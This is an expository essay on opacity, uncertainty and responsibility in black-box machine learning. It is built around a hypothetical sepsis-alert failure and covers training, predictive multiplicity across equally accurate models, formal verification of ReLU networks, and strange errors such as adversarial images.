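# Black-Box Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decisions: Uncertainty and Responsibility

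## What a black box is and what its users do not know

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. People write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit past examples, and those numbers then determine what the program does with a new case. Hospitals use such programs to flag patients who may be getting worse, banks to score loan applicants, police forces to match faces, and armed forces to pick out objects in drone footage. People call such a program a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain how one led to the other. Often its makers cannot explain it either. This matters most when an output does harm, because somebody relied on it and somebody may have to answer for it. What we can fairly ask of them depends in part on whether there was anything for them to know.

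In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an alert system for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every fifteen minutes, the system uses each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next twelve hours. A score above 0.6 sends an alert to the nurse's phone. One night, a man recovering from bowel surgery scores about 0.2 from evening until morning, so no alert goes out. The nurse, who has eleven other patients and has seen the system catch cases that the staff would have missed, does not call a doctor. By the time anyone examines the man, he is in septic shock, and he dies two days later. The company that built the system cooperates fully and hands over the program, the training records and the logs. Its engineers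 feed that night's measurements back in and get 0.2 again, but nobody can explain why the system gives that score.

The company here is the system's developer, the hospital its deployer and the nurse its user. Each of them was ignorant of something that night, though not of the same thing. (If none of them turns out to meet the conditions for blame, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

### Weights, training and use

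The simplest ancestor of today's systems is the perceptron, which dates from the 1950s. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and another if it doesn't. Suppose a toy sepsis alert gives 2 points for a pulse above 90 and 3 points for a temperature above 38 °C, and goes off when the total exceeds 4. The weights are 2 and 3, and anyone can see from them and the threshold that the alert goes off only when both signs are present. A modern neural network stacks units like this in many layers, each feeding the next. It has millions or billions of weights, none of which comes with a label such as "pulse".

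A training program, not a person, sets those weights. They typically start as more or less random numbers. The program takes the record of a past patient, computes a score, measures how far the score was from what happened to that patient, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a very large number of times with more records. There are too many weights for anyone to monitor the process directly, as *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out. Inspecting the finished model doesn't easily reveal how it works either, so it is very hard to tell which patterns its predictions rest on.

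Once trained, the system uses arithmetic to compute a score from a new patient's numbers and the weights. Each such execution, on a particular machine with a particular input, is a run. The weights usually stay the same between runs, but developers do retrain systems that are already in use. The same input can then get a different output than it did last month, and the user cannot work out why. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from this effect.

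### Opaque to whom?

Most philosophers start from a definition written for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

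On this definition, opacity is always opacity to someone. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that it varies with what an individual knows and is trying to find out, and with the limits on what a population of agents can take in. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that a process may become less opaque to a person as she learns more about it, though only down to a limit set by essential opacity.

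A reader of Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) objected that refrigerators and mountain bikes are also opaque by this standard, since he has no idea how they work. They are opaque to him, but Schliesser replied that the notion is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader added that what matters is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes of a failure. Experts generally can do this for a refrigerator, but they tried and failed with the sepsis alert.

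Jenna Burrell's 2016 list of three sources of opacity in machine learning helps explain why they got nowhere. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third is the scale and complexity of the learned system, which prevent even people who have full access and can read code from understanding it. In the invented case, the company is cooperating and its engineers can read code, so only scale and complexity are left. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes much the same point: people competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to go through.

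Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and distinguishes three things that skilled people with full access might still not know. They might not know the algorithm, meaning the high-level rule that takes inputs to outputs. They might know the algorithm but not how the code carries it out. Cosmologists, for example, found coding errors in their standard software only when they compared the results of two packages that were supposed to compute the same thing. Or they might understand the program but not know what happened on one run, with its actual hardware and data. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal. She treats knowledge of each as a kind of transparency and argues that a person can have any one without the others.

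Suppose the hospital's run had no errors, such as a sensor slipping off or a laboratory value entered under the wrong unit. The engineers also have the code, but they lack transparency of the algorithm. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms. The engineers know the training procedure because they wrote it, but they don't know the rule it produced, at least not in any form shorter than the full list of weights. Even knowing the training procedure may be of limited use. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), designers with complete access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns.

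Beisbart (2021), also writing about simulations in *Opacity thought through*, doubts that a failure to know all the steps captures what bothers people. One problem is the phrase "relevant elements". If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so it isn't opaque. If it is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart also imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may know that one variable was above 0.8 at one step, when two others were each above 0.1, and that the same variable was above 1 at the next step, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have come out if some step had gone differently. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to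 the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits the hospital better than Humphreys's wording does, because the hospital's engineers are in roughly Susan's position. They can recompute every multiplication behind the 0.2, but that hasn't helped them understand why it arose.

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from working scientists' complaints about machine learning, including that they struggle to predict what the models will output. He asks whether Humphreys's opacity explains these complaints, and concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is only part of the cause. Researchers also lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. For the sepsis alert, such a description might be "a fever counts for little in the first days after surgery". A doctor could use, test or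 object to that statement, but it does not appear in the list of weights, even if it is true of them.

Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should refer to all these difficulties or only to one central problem. An intermediate definition is enough for most purposes: opacity is a person's lack of knowledge of the parts of a process that matter for understanding its output.

### Failing to predict and failing to explain

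The scientists complained about prediction, while the hospital's engineers are struggling with explanation. The two problems often occur together and are easy to confuse. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two demands, that a system do what we expect and that it do so for intelligible reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can say what a system will do. They say it does not matter whether the output follows logically from the system's workings. An output can be formally correct, given how the system works, even if nobody could have foreseen it when the system went into service.

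People can often predict an outcome without being able to explain it. A nurse might notice after a few months that the alert nearly always goes off for dialysis patients. She can then predict the alert without knowing why it happens. In Creel's more thorough example, someone with a network's weights and a new image could, in principle, trace the response of every unit through every layer and so predict how the network will classify the image. That person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

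It is also possible to explain a failure that nobody could predict. Suppose that on some other night the alert had failed because the laboratory's computer went down at nine and no blood results reached the system. Nobody would have predicted this, but it is easy to explain. Another of Schliesser's readers, who builds mathematical models for planning and logistics, writes that in most cases nobody can predict such a model's output by looking at its inputs, but an expert can later examine the specific case and show how the inputs combined to produce the result. Air-crash investigators do something similar with flight recorders and wreckage. Schliesser worries that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no equivalent of the flight recorder, so people learn less from each failure than they should.

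In the sepsis case, both foresight and an explanation are missing. Foresight would have helped the nurse before the patient died. An explanation can help only after the death, when the family needs it, as does whoever must decide whether to keep using the system.

### A coin and a bald man

So far "not knowing" has covered both questions whose answers nobody happens to have and questions that may have no answer at all. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, uses a coin to separate two kinds of uncertainty. He asks someone for the probability that the coin he is about to flip will land heads, and they say "50–50". He flips it, peeks, covers it, and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat "50–50". The number is the same, but the kind of uncertainty has changed. Before the toss it was aleatoric (often called "aleatory"),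 meaning that we attribute it to chance in the thing we are predicting. After the toss no chance is left. The uncertainty is now epistemic, meaning that it comes from someone's lack of knowledge, because Spiegelhalter has seen the result and the other person hasn't.

Sometimes he uses a coin with two heads. The audience's first answer of "50–50" depended on their trust in him, though it felt like a judgment about chance. LRCFS, a forensic-science research centre at the University of Dundee, classes doubts about the coin's two sides and the tosser's fairness as epistemic. Checking both sides removes the doubt about the coin, earlier tosses reduce the doubt about the tosser, and only the uncertainty that remains is aleatoric.

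Whether uncertainty counts as "aleatoric" therefore depends on the information available. Someone who could measure the coin's spin and speed as it left the thumb might predict the result correctly more than half the time. Using the label also does not require believing that the outcome is undetermined, and Spiegelhalter deliberately avoids the question of whether the everyday world is deterministic.

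Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact yet, or no fact at all, that would settle the question. The coin about to be tossed is a case of "no fact yet" only if the present state of the world doesn't already fix how it will land. The stock example of "no fact at all" is whether a man with thinning hair is bald. We could count every hair and measure every patch of scalp and still be unable to answer. On the most natural reading, our use of the word "bald" doesn't determine whether it applies to him, so there is no hidden fact to discover. Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, reply that there is a sharp boundary between bald and not bald, but that we cannot know where it is. If they are right, this is a case of incurable epistemic uncertainty instead. So whether a given question is indeterminate can itself be disputed.

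Questions of all these kinds arise about the man in the hospital. At six in the evening, whether he would develop sepsis was like the coin about to be tossed. If a blood sample drawn at two in the morning sat in a rack until breakfast, its contents were like the coin under the hand. If his organs were only just beginning to fail at two, "did he have sepsis at two?" may be like "is he bald?", and two doctors with the complete chart might answer differently without either having missed anything. The same problem can arise in the training data, since somebody had to mark each past patient as a case of sepsis or not.

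The score of 0.2 is like the covered coin because the computation has already happened and its result is in the log, although rounding and deliberate random sampling complicate this for some systems. It is less clear that the question "why 0.2?" has exactly one correct answer.

### Doubt about the patient and doubt about the model

Machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more narrowly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which aleatoric uncertainty reflects irreducible variability in the data and epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, for instance because it had too few training examples. Both terms describe uncertainty in the model's prediction about a case, here the patient. They do not cover the nurse's uncertainty about the model, such as whether it works well for surgical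 patients or what score it would have given if the man's temperature had been a degree higher.

The uncertainty in a model's prediction can be entirely separate from the user's uncertainty about how the model works. If a program returns 0.5 for every coin toss, its predictions are as uncertain as possible, but its user understands it perfectly. A user may have no idea how a neural network produced a prediction of 0.99.

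The same confusion arises when people ask for reasons. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and notes that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart. The dead man's family could ask why he scored 0.2, or why his infection took the course it did. A perfect answer to one might not help answer the other, because a model can predict well from proxies that play no part in causing the illness. Greif reports a related distinction between not understanding how a model operates and not understanding what it represents.

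People are also imperfect judges of how well they know a model. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels to its users. In a study with 200 participants, they compared the answers with how well people could predict the outputs of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. People who found the system more predictable tended to predict it better. But adding explanations to the outputs changed how predictable the system felt without improving or worsening people's predictions. Making the system more random worsened their predictions, but they found it no less predictable.

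The remedies differ as well. If the hospital checks the alert against ten thousand of its own past patients, the staff will learn how often people who score 0.2 go on to develop sepsis, and perhaps that the rate is higher after bowel surgery, but the check would not have changed the man's score. If the company instead retrains the model on many more surgical patients, the scores may become much more accurate, but the nurse will have to learn how the new model behaves.

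## How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

When the company retrains its sepsis model, the training program will most likely adjust the weights by gradient descent, the usual method. An example with two invented patients shows how gradient descent works.

### Gradient descent on two patients

Suppose the model has only two inputs, a fast pulse and a fever, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is the sum of the weights of whichever signs are present. The starting weights, chosen at random, are 0.1 for pulse and 0.3 for fever. The first patient had both signs and later developed sepsis, so the right answer is 1, but the model gives 0.4. The program measures this error with a formula called a loss function. A common choice is to square the difference between the right answer and the score, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

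The program then works out how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Here both slopes are −1.2, so raising either weight would reduce the loss. The size of the correction also depends on a small number called the learning rate:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.12, to 0.22 and 0.42, and the same patient would now score 0.64. The second patient had a fever but a normal pulse, and did not develop sepsis. The model gives 0.42 when the right answer is 0, so the program lowers the fever weight to 0.336 and leaves the pulse weight unchanged, because that input was 0. The program repeats this for every record, often going through the full set several times. In a real network, the program has to calculate slopes through many layers, but the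 correction works the same way.

If the two patients had come in the opposite order, the weights would have ended up at 0.232 and 0.372 instead of 0.22 and 0.336. There is no medical reason to prefer either pair.

People do make many of the decisions, including which past patients to include, what counts as sepsis, which loss function to use, how many layers the network has, how large the learning rate is and when to stop. They then test the program on records it did not train on, and if they don't like the result, they change the settings and start again. Some of these choices rest on little more than trial and error. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained networks to read medical images. They tried three learning rates and kept the best, then ran 15 passes through the breast ultrasounds but only one through the chest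 X-rays.

Nobody chooses the finished weights. The starting weights and the order of the records usually come from a random-number generator, which begins from a number called a seed. An engineer may choose the seed, but she can't predict how changing it from 7 to 8 would affect any patient.

### Why the learning itself is hard to understand

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl use "learning opacity" to mean that we don't understand how a neural network's weights change during training. They trace this opacity to three features that neural networks share with complex natural systems.

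One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate this with a formula from population biology that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while a start of 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For neural networks, they cite experiments on the range from which the program draws its starting weights. In one experiment, changing the range altered the error on test cases by up to 12%. In another, a network learned successfully with one range but never reached a stable result with a different one. Researchers can seldom predict such effects without running the training.

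Each correction also affects later ones. In the toy model, the second patient's correction to the fever weight depended on how the first patient's correction had changed it. In a large network, each correction can depend on all the current weights, and it changes the slopes for the next correction. Researchers have struggled to find a usable theory that predicts how the weights of a realistic network will change during training, so they generalise from experiments, which can have biased designs or produce results that don't replicate.

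Finally, training is sensitive to the data, including its order. One team taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, beginning with the easy cases of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network's final performance depended on when they switched to the harder shapes. In another experiment, an invisibly small change to one training image flipped a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

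Stein and Raidl conclude that removing these features would fundamentally change how the systems learn, and that some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible. This is only partly convincing. They grant that researchers can watch every weight change, but researchers can't foresee what a change of settings will do and have no short description of what happened. Both are gaps in knowledge, and Stein and Raidl suggest that a coarser description might fill some of them. For instance, in one of their own examples, ecologists have no workable formula for each hunt by each predator, but they do have equations for how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

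Sensitivity to the starting point is also avoidable. Logistic regression, an older method that typically learns one weight per input, has a bowl-shaped loss, so a suitable search reaches the same lowest point wherever it starts. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much researchers could inflate their results by trying up to 100 seeds and reporting the best. Across 1,965 datasets, the gain was zero for logistic regression. For random forests, which combine the votes of many partly randomised decision trees, the gain grew with the number of seeds.

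Developers who want to keep a more flexible method can average many models, each trained on a different subsample of the data. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves that, with enough models, this makes any learning method stable to the seed. But an average of a hundred networks is no easier to understand than one network. Stein and Raidl's conclusion is most defensible when it is applied to a detailed account of how one large network reached its weights, because nobody currently has such an account that is much shorter than a replay of the training.

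### Many rules fit the same data

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 3 and 7 over 4 and 6. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that most modern training has the same problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases of the same kind as the training data. The procedure returns one of these models, and testing it on those cases can't show how it differs from the rest.

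Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in some of their random starting weights. Two of them gave almost equally reliable risk estimates for photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed markedly for a fifth type absent from the training data.

They also trained several versions of a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients, using records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Then they shifted the recorded time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that don't bear directly on the diagnosis. All the versions performed worse, but by different amounts. Two that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times from the other. Evidently both had learned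 to use when and how staff order tests, one much more than the other.

In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from training, and the model did just as well on the ordinary test, so using it had never been necessary. The developers could rule out a dependence on the time of day once they had thought of it, but it is harder to rule out a dependence nobody suspects.

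### Two models with a hundred errors each

Equally accurate models can also disagree about ordinary patients, even when the camera hasn't changed. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) calls this predictive multiplicity. Simple arithmetic shows how much such models can disagree.

Suppose two models each answer yes or no for 1,000 patients, and each is wrong about 100 of them, so the hospital sees 90% accuracy from both. How often they disagree depends on how much their errors overlap, which doesn't affect their accuracy. If they are wrong about the same 100 patients, they agree on everyone, because each patient has only one possible wrong answer. If none of their errors overlap, they disagree on 200 patients, 100 that the first gets wrong and 100 that the second gets wrong. If they share 60 errors, each has 40 of its own, and they disagree on 80.

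Marx and colleagues prove that the share of people on whom two models disagree is at most twice the better model's error rate, plus whatever extra error we allow the other. If the first model makes 100 errors and a rival makes 110, they could therefore disagree on as many as 210 patients. The more accurate the models are, the fewer people they can disagree on.

When more than two models are compared, the choice of model can affect even more people. In one example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, four models each get a different quarter of 100 cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and all four never agree on any case. The paper also examines records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It reports a rival model that was only 1% less accurate than the best simple model but gave the opposite answer for over 17% of people. Across all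 rivals within that 1% margin, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

These figures come from a deliberate search for rival models that disagree. They show what could happen, but not how often a developer who simply trained the model again would get different answers.

### What happens when people retrain

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 101 models, each on records drawn at random from the same training set, with some records repeated and others left out. For each person in a separate test set, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen models would agree, which they call self-consistency. It is 1 if all the models agree, about 0.5 if they split evenly, and below 0.7 if 19 or more disagree with the majority.

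With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half the people scored below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly, so the prediction from any one of them was close to a coin toss. On Old Adult, a set of census records for predicting incomes, most people scored above 0.9. The problem varies greatly between tasks.

Cooper and colleagues also combined the models into a group that gives no prediction when too many of them disagree. On Old Adult, the error rate was about 8% for the people who received a prediction, but would have been close to 40% for the rest. Many of the unstable predictions were also wrong, which is one reason researchers use disagreement among models as a measure of uncertainty. On COMPAS, however, the group would have given no prediction for almost half of the people.

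Resampling changes the training data, so it can't isolate the effect of the random seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the two effects by training each type of model 100 times on resampled data and 100 times on fixed data with different seeds. They used simulated patients and the records of a large heart-attack trial. With 5,000 simulated patients, every type of model was right about 74% of the time. But in the neural networks, changing only the seed could shift an individual's estimated risk about as much as resampling the data. Estimates from logistic regression varied much less. For these tasks, a hospital could have used logistic regression and had the same accuracy with less arbitrary risk estimates.

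A shift in estimated risk matters if it crosses the threshold for a decision. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* gives the example of a doctor who considers prescribing a statin when a patient's estimated risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. Models built on different samples may put the same patient on different sides of that threshold. With a large dataset, this seldom happened except to people whose estimated risk was very close to 10%.

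Medical imaging shows the same range. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of image type and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. In one set of blood-cell networks, only 1.2% of images got different answers from different networks, compared with 50% in a breast-ultrasound set trained on just 546 images. Larger networks gave more consistent answers when they were also more accurate, but otherwise size made little difference.

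Their phrase "equally valid" needs qualifying, though. The breast-ultrasound networks differed in accuracy by as much as 16%, but the authors still counted them as equals because 156 test images were too few to tell them apart statistically. A stricter test, which compares networks image by image, found that only about 12% of the networks for one set of abdominal scans were indistinguishable from the best. So some networks appear tied only because we don't know which is better, and more test cases could show us.

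The strongest evidence that multiplicity can be modest comes from Catalonia, where prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares 78 simple scoring models built from records of releases there. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The models mostly made the same mistakes, as in the case where both models are wrong about the same 100 patients. Singh and Castillo also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score and that error rates be similar across groups, which may have excluded some models that would have disagreed.

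A different score does not always lead to a different decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put over 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. Showing officers the higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But these officers read whole applications and used the score as a rough guide. The nurse in the sepsis case had no score to weigh, because no alert went off.

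### What was the reason?

Suppose the company retrains its sepsis model with 100 different seeds, and each new model is as accurate as the original. If 97 of them also score the man who died below the 0.6 threshold, the seed had little to do with the lack of an alert that night. But if 45 of them score him above it, a doctor might have come to his bedside if an engineer had happened to type in a different seed.

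Even in the second case, the model in use gave 0.2 because of its weights and the man's measurements, however hard that reason is to put into words. But if his family asks why the hospital used a model that missed him when an equally good one would have caught him, the answer is the random seed used in training, which had nothing to do with him. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for a similar case, in which one model refuses someone a loan that an equally accurate model would approve.

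The hospital could reply that it chose the model for its good record. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points to a practice in law and ethics of judging decisions by the reasons behind them. A good record is a reason for using the model, but it is an equally good reason for using any of the 45 models that would have sent an alert, so it can't explain why this patient got no alert. To find such cases, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much models' predictions conflict for each individual.

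Even when the models agree about a prisoner, their reasons may differ. Singh and Castillo's models often gave the same answer although their weights differed widely, so one might rate a prisoner as high-risk mainly for his age at first offence and another mainly for his lack of education. Marx and colleagues recall that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 2001 how we can tell which explanation is correct when several models fit the data equally well but each explains it differently. Each explanation may accurately describe its own model without showing what causes people to reoffend.

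There may therefore be no answer to whether a good model would have sent an alert. If more patients' records would show that one of the models is better, the uncertainty is epistemic. If the models tie on everything the hospital has asked for, no fact makes one of them the right one, and somebody has to add a requirement. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest score that any of their models assigned, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic model, this raised accuracy from about 65% to 71%, but it also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A hospital worried about missing sepsis might do the opposite and send an alert if any model's score passes the threshold, which would mean more false alarms for a nurse with twelve patients.

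## Why outputs are hard to foresee even with every weight known

Suppose the hospital picks one of the equally accurate models, the company freezes its weights, and the same measurements always produce the same score. The weights then determine the score of every patient who could be admitted. The engineers have all the weights, but they still can't say in advance which patients the system will miss.

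### A network small enough to compute by hand

The ReLU, a common unit in modern networks, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. We call the unit "on" when it outputs a positive number and "off" when it outputs 0.

A toy alert system takes temperature as its only input, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (a dangerous fever). The input passes through three identical layers, each with two units. The first unit doubles the layer's input. The second doubles it and subtracts 1, but outputs 0 until the layer's input passes 0.5. The layer's result is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. The system sends an alert if the last layer's result is above 0.6.

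For a patient at 0.3, the first layer gives 0.6, because its second unit is off. In the second layer the units give 1.2 and 0.2, and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. In the third they give 1.6 and 0.6, so the score is 0.4. Two warmer patients go through the same steps:

| Temperature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
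| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |

The alert turns on as the fever rises, then turns off as the fever rises further. The system has only six units, but this fault is hard to see in its weights until someone works through a few patients. With ten layers instead of three, a temperature of 0.300 scores 0.8 and a temperature of 0.301 scores 0.224. Each layer doubles a small difference between inputs, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

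This network has a shortcut that lets someone skip the layers. They multiply the temperature by 1,024, divide by 2 and keep the remainder. The score is the remainder if it is 1 or less, and 2 minus the remainder otherwise. For 0.301, the product is 308.224 and the remainder is 0.224, which is the score. The shortcut works because every layer does the same thing. It is the sort of higher-level description that Beisbart says researchers lack for machine learning. The sepsis model may have a shortcut too, but nobody has found one, so the engineers have to run the model.

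Running the system takes a fraction of a second, but it requires a patient's measurements. A nurse would like to know what the system will output for future patients, whose measurements don't exist yet, and a company would like to know what it will output for all patients. If the system used only ten measurements with a hundred possible values each, there would be 10^20 combinations. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

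### Counting the patterns

A more compact way to describe a ReLU network completely is to list its straight-line formulas, each of which holds as long as the same units stay on. In the three-layer toy network, the score is 8 × temperature − 2 between 0.25 and 0.375, and 4 − 8 × temperature between 0.375 and 0.5. Eight such formulas cover every temperature from 0 to 1.

Larger networks need far more formulas. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow at most 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these can never occur. The ten-layer toy network has 20 units, which would allow about a million patterns, but the first unit in each layer is on for practically every input, which leaves 1,024. If 300 units are arranged in six layers of 50 and the network has five inputs, a standard geometric argument reduces the upper bound to about 2 × 10^38, which is still far too many to read through.

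### What a proof can cover

We can sometimes prove something about a whole range of inputs without trying each one. For example, we can prove that the three-layer toy sends an alert at every temperature from 0.33 to 0.42. Two straight-line formulas cover this range and meet at 0.375. A straight line is always lowest at one of its ends, so we only need to check 0.33, 0.375 and 0.42. Their scores are 0.64, 1 and 0.64, all high enough for an alert, so every temperature in between must trigger one too.

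For larger networks, formal verification software checks whether any input in a given range breaks a rule, trying to rule out whole groups of patterns of active and inactive units at once. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that no input in the range breaks the rule or finds one that does. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested such a tool, Reluplex, on networks of 300 units that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input quickly confirms whether it breaks the rule, but a method that always found such inputs quickly would show that P equals NP, meaning that a huge family of other hard problems could also be solved quickly.

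The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, a ReLU that receives 1 − x − y − z outputs 1 when all three are 0, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting that output from 1 therefore gives 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. Enough of these units can encode a puzzle with thousands of interlocking conditions. Deciding whether the network can ever reach a certain output is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

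Many computer scientists have also accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time needed to solve such puzzles grows exponentially with their size. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a disproof wouldn't show that P equals NP. OpenAI's disproof also wouldn't give the hospital a faster way to check its network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

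The NP-completeness of verification describes the hardest cases across all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to check. Verification tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, though mostly for narrow questions, such as whether any tiny change to one particular picture would alter its label.

Proofs are also limited to rules that someone can write in terms of the inputs. The hospital could ask for a proof that a higher temperature never lowers the score when everything else stays the same, but not for a proof that the system never misses sepsis. That would require a formula that identifies the patients who will develop sepsis from their pulse, temperature and blood results, and the hospital uses a network because no such formula exists.

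Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes systems whose workings experts don't know from cases of "deep opacity", where experts cannot know what the system might do, even after their best efforts. Taken literally, this description of deep opacity doesn't fit a network with fixed weights that always gives the same output for the same input, because engineers with unlimited time could list every output. Their uncertainty about the network is therefore epistemic, even if they never have the time to remove it.

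### Small changes and strange errors

The ten-layer toy network exaggerates how sensitive a network can be, but real ones have a related weakness. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Goodfellow's explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and someone shifts every input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.01. So a developer can test a network on thousands of noisy photographs without finding the change that would fool it.

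Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, use the panda to introduce strange errors, which are mistakes that no competent person would make, so human experience doesn't lead us to expect them. They borrow a thought experiment from Humphreys about a man called Roger, who judges whether photographs show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such an error would undermine our confidence in what Roger seemed to know about cubes, even though it barely changes his accuracy.

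Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who correctly judges whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an AI that does so in 990. They argue that the AI's lower error count is not enough reason to believe it whenever the two disagree, because the count leaves out what the errors are like.

If the count holds for another thousand similar patients, following the AI would mean 40 fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to use it, however bizarre the remaining ten are. But an oncologist's colleagues know roughly where oncologists go wrong, perhaps with rare tumours or borderline kidney function, and can ask for a second opinion in those cases. Nobody has a comparable idea of which patients the AI will get wrong, so the hospital doesn't know which ones to check twice.

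Strange errors are also easier to catch in image labels than in patient risk scores. Anyone can see the mistake when a model labels a panda a gibbon, but a sepsis risk score of 0.2 for a patient who will be in septic shock by morning looks the same as a correct one.

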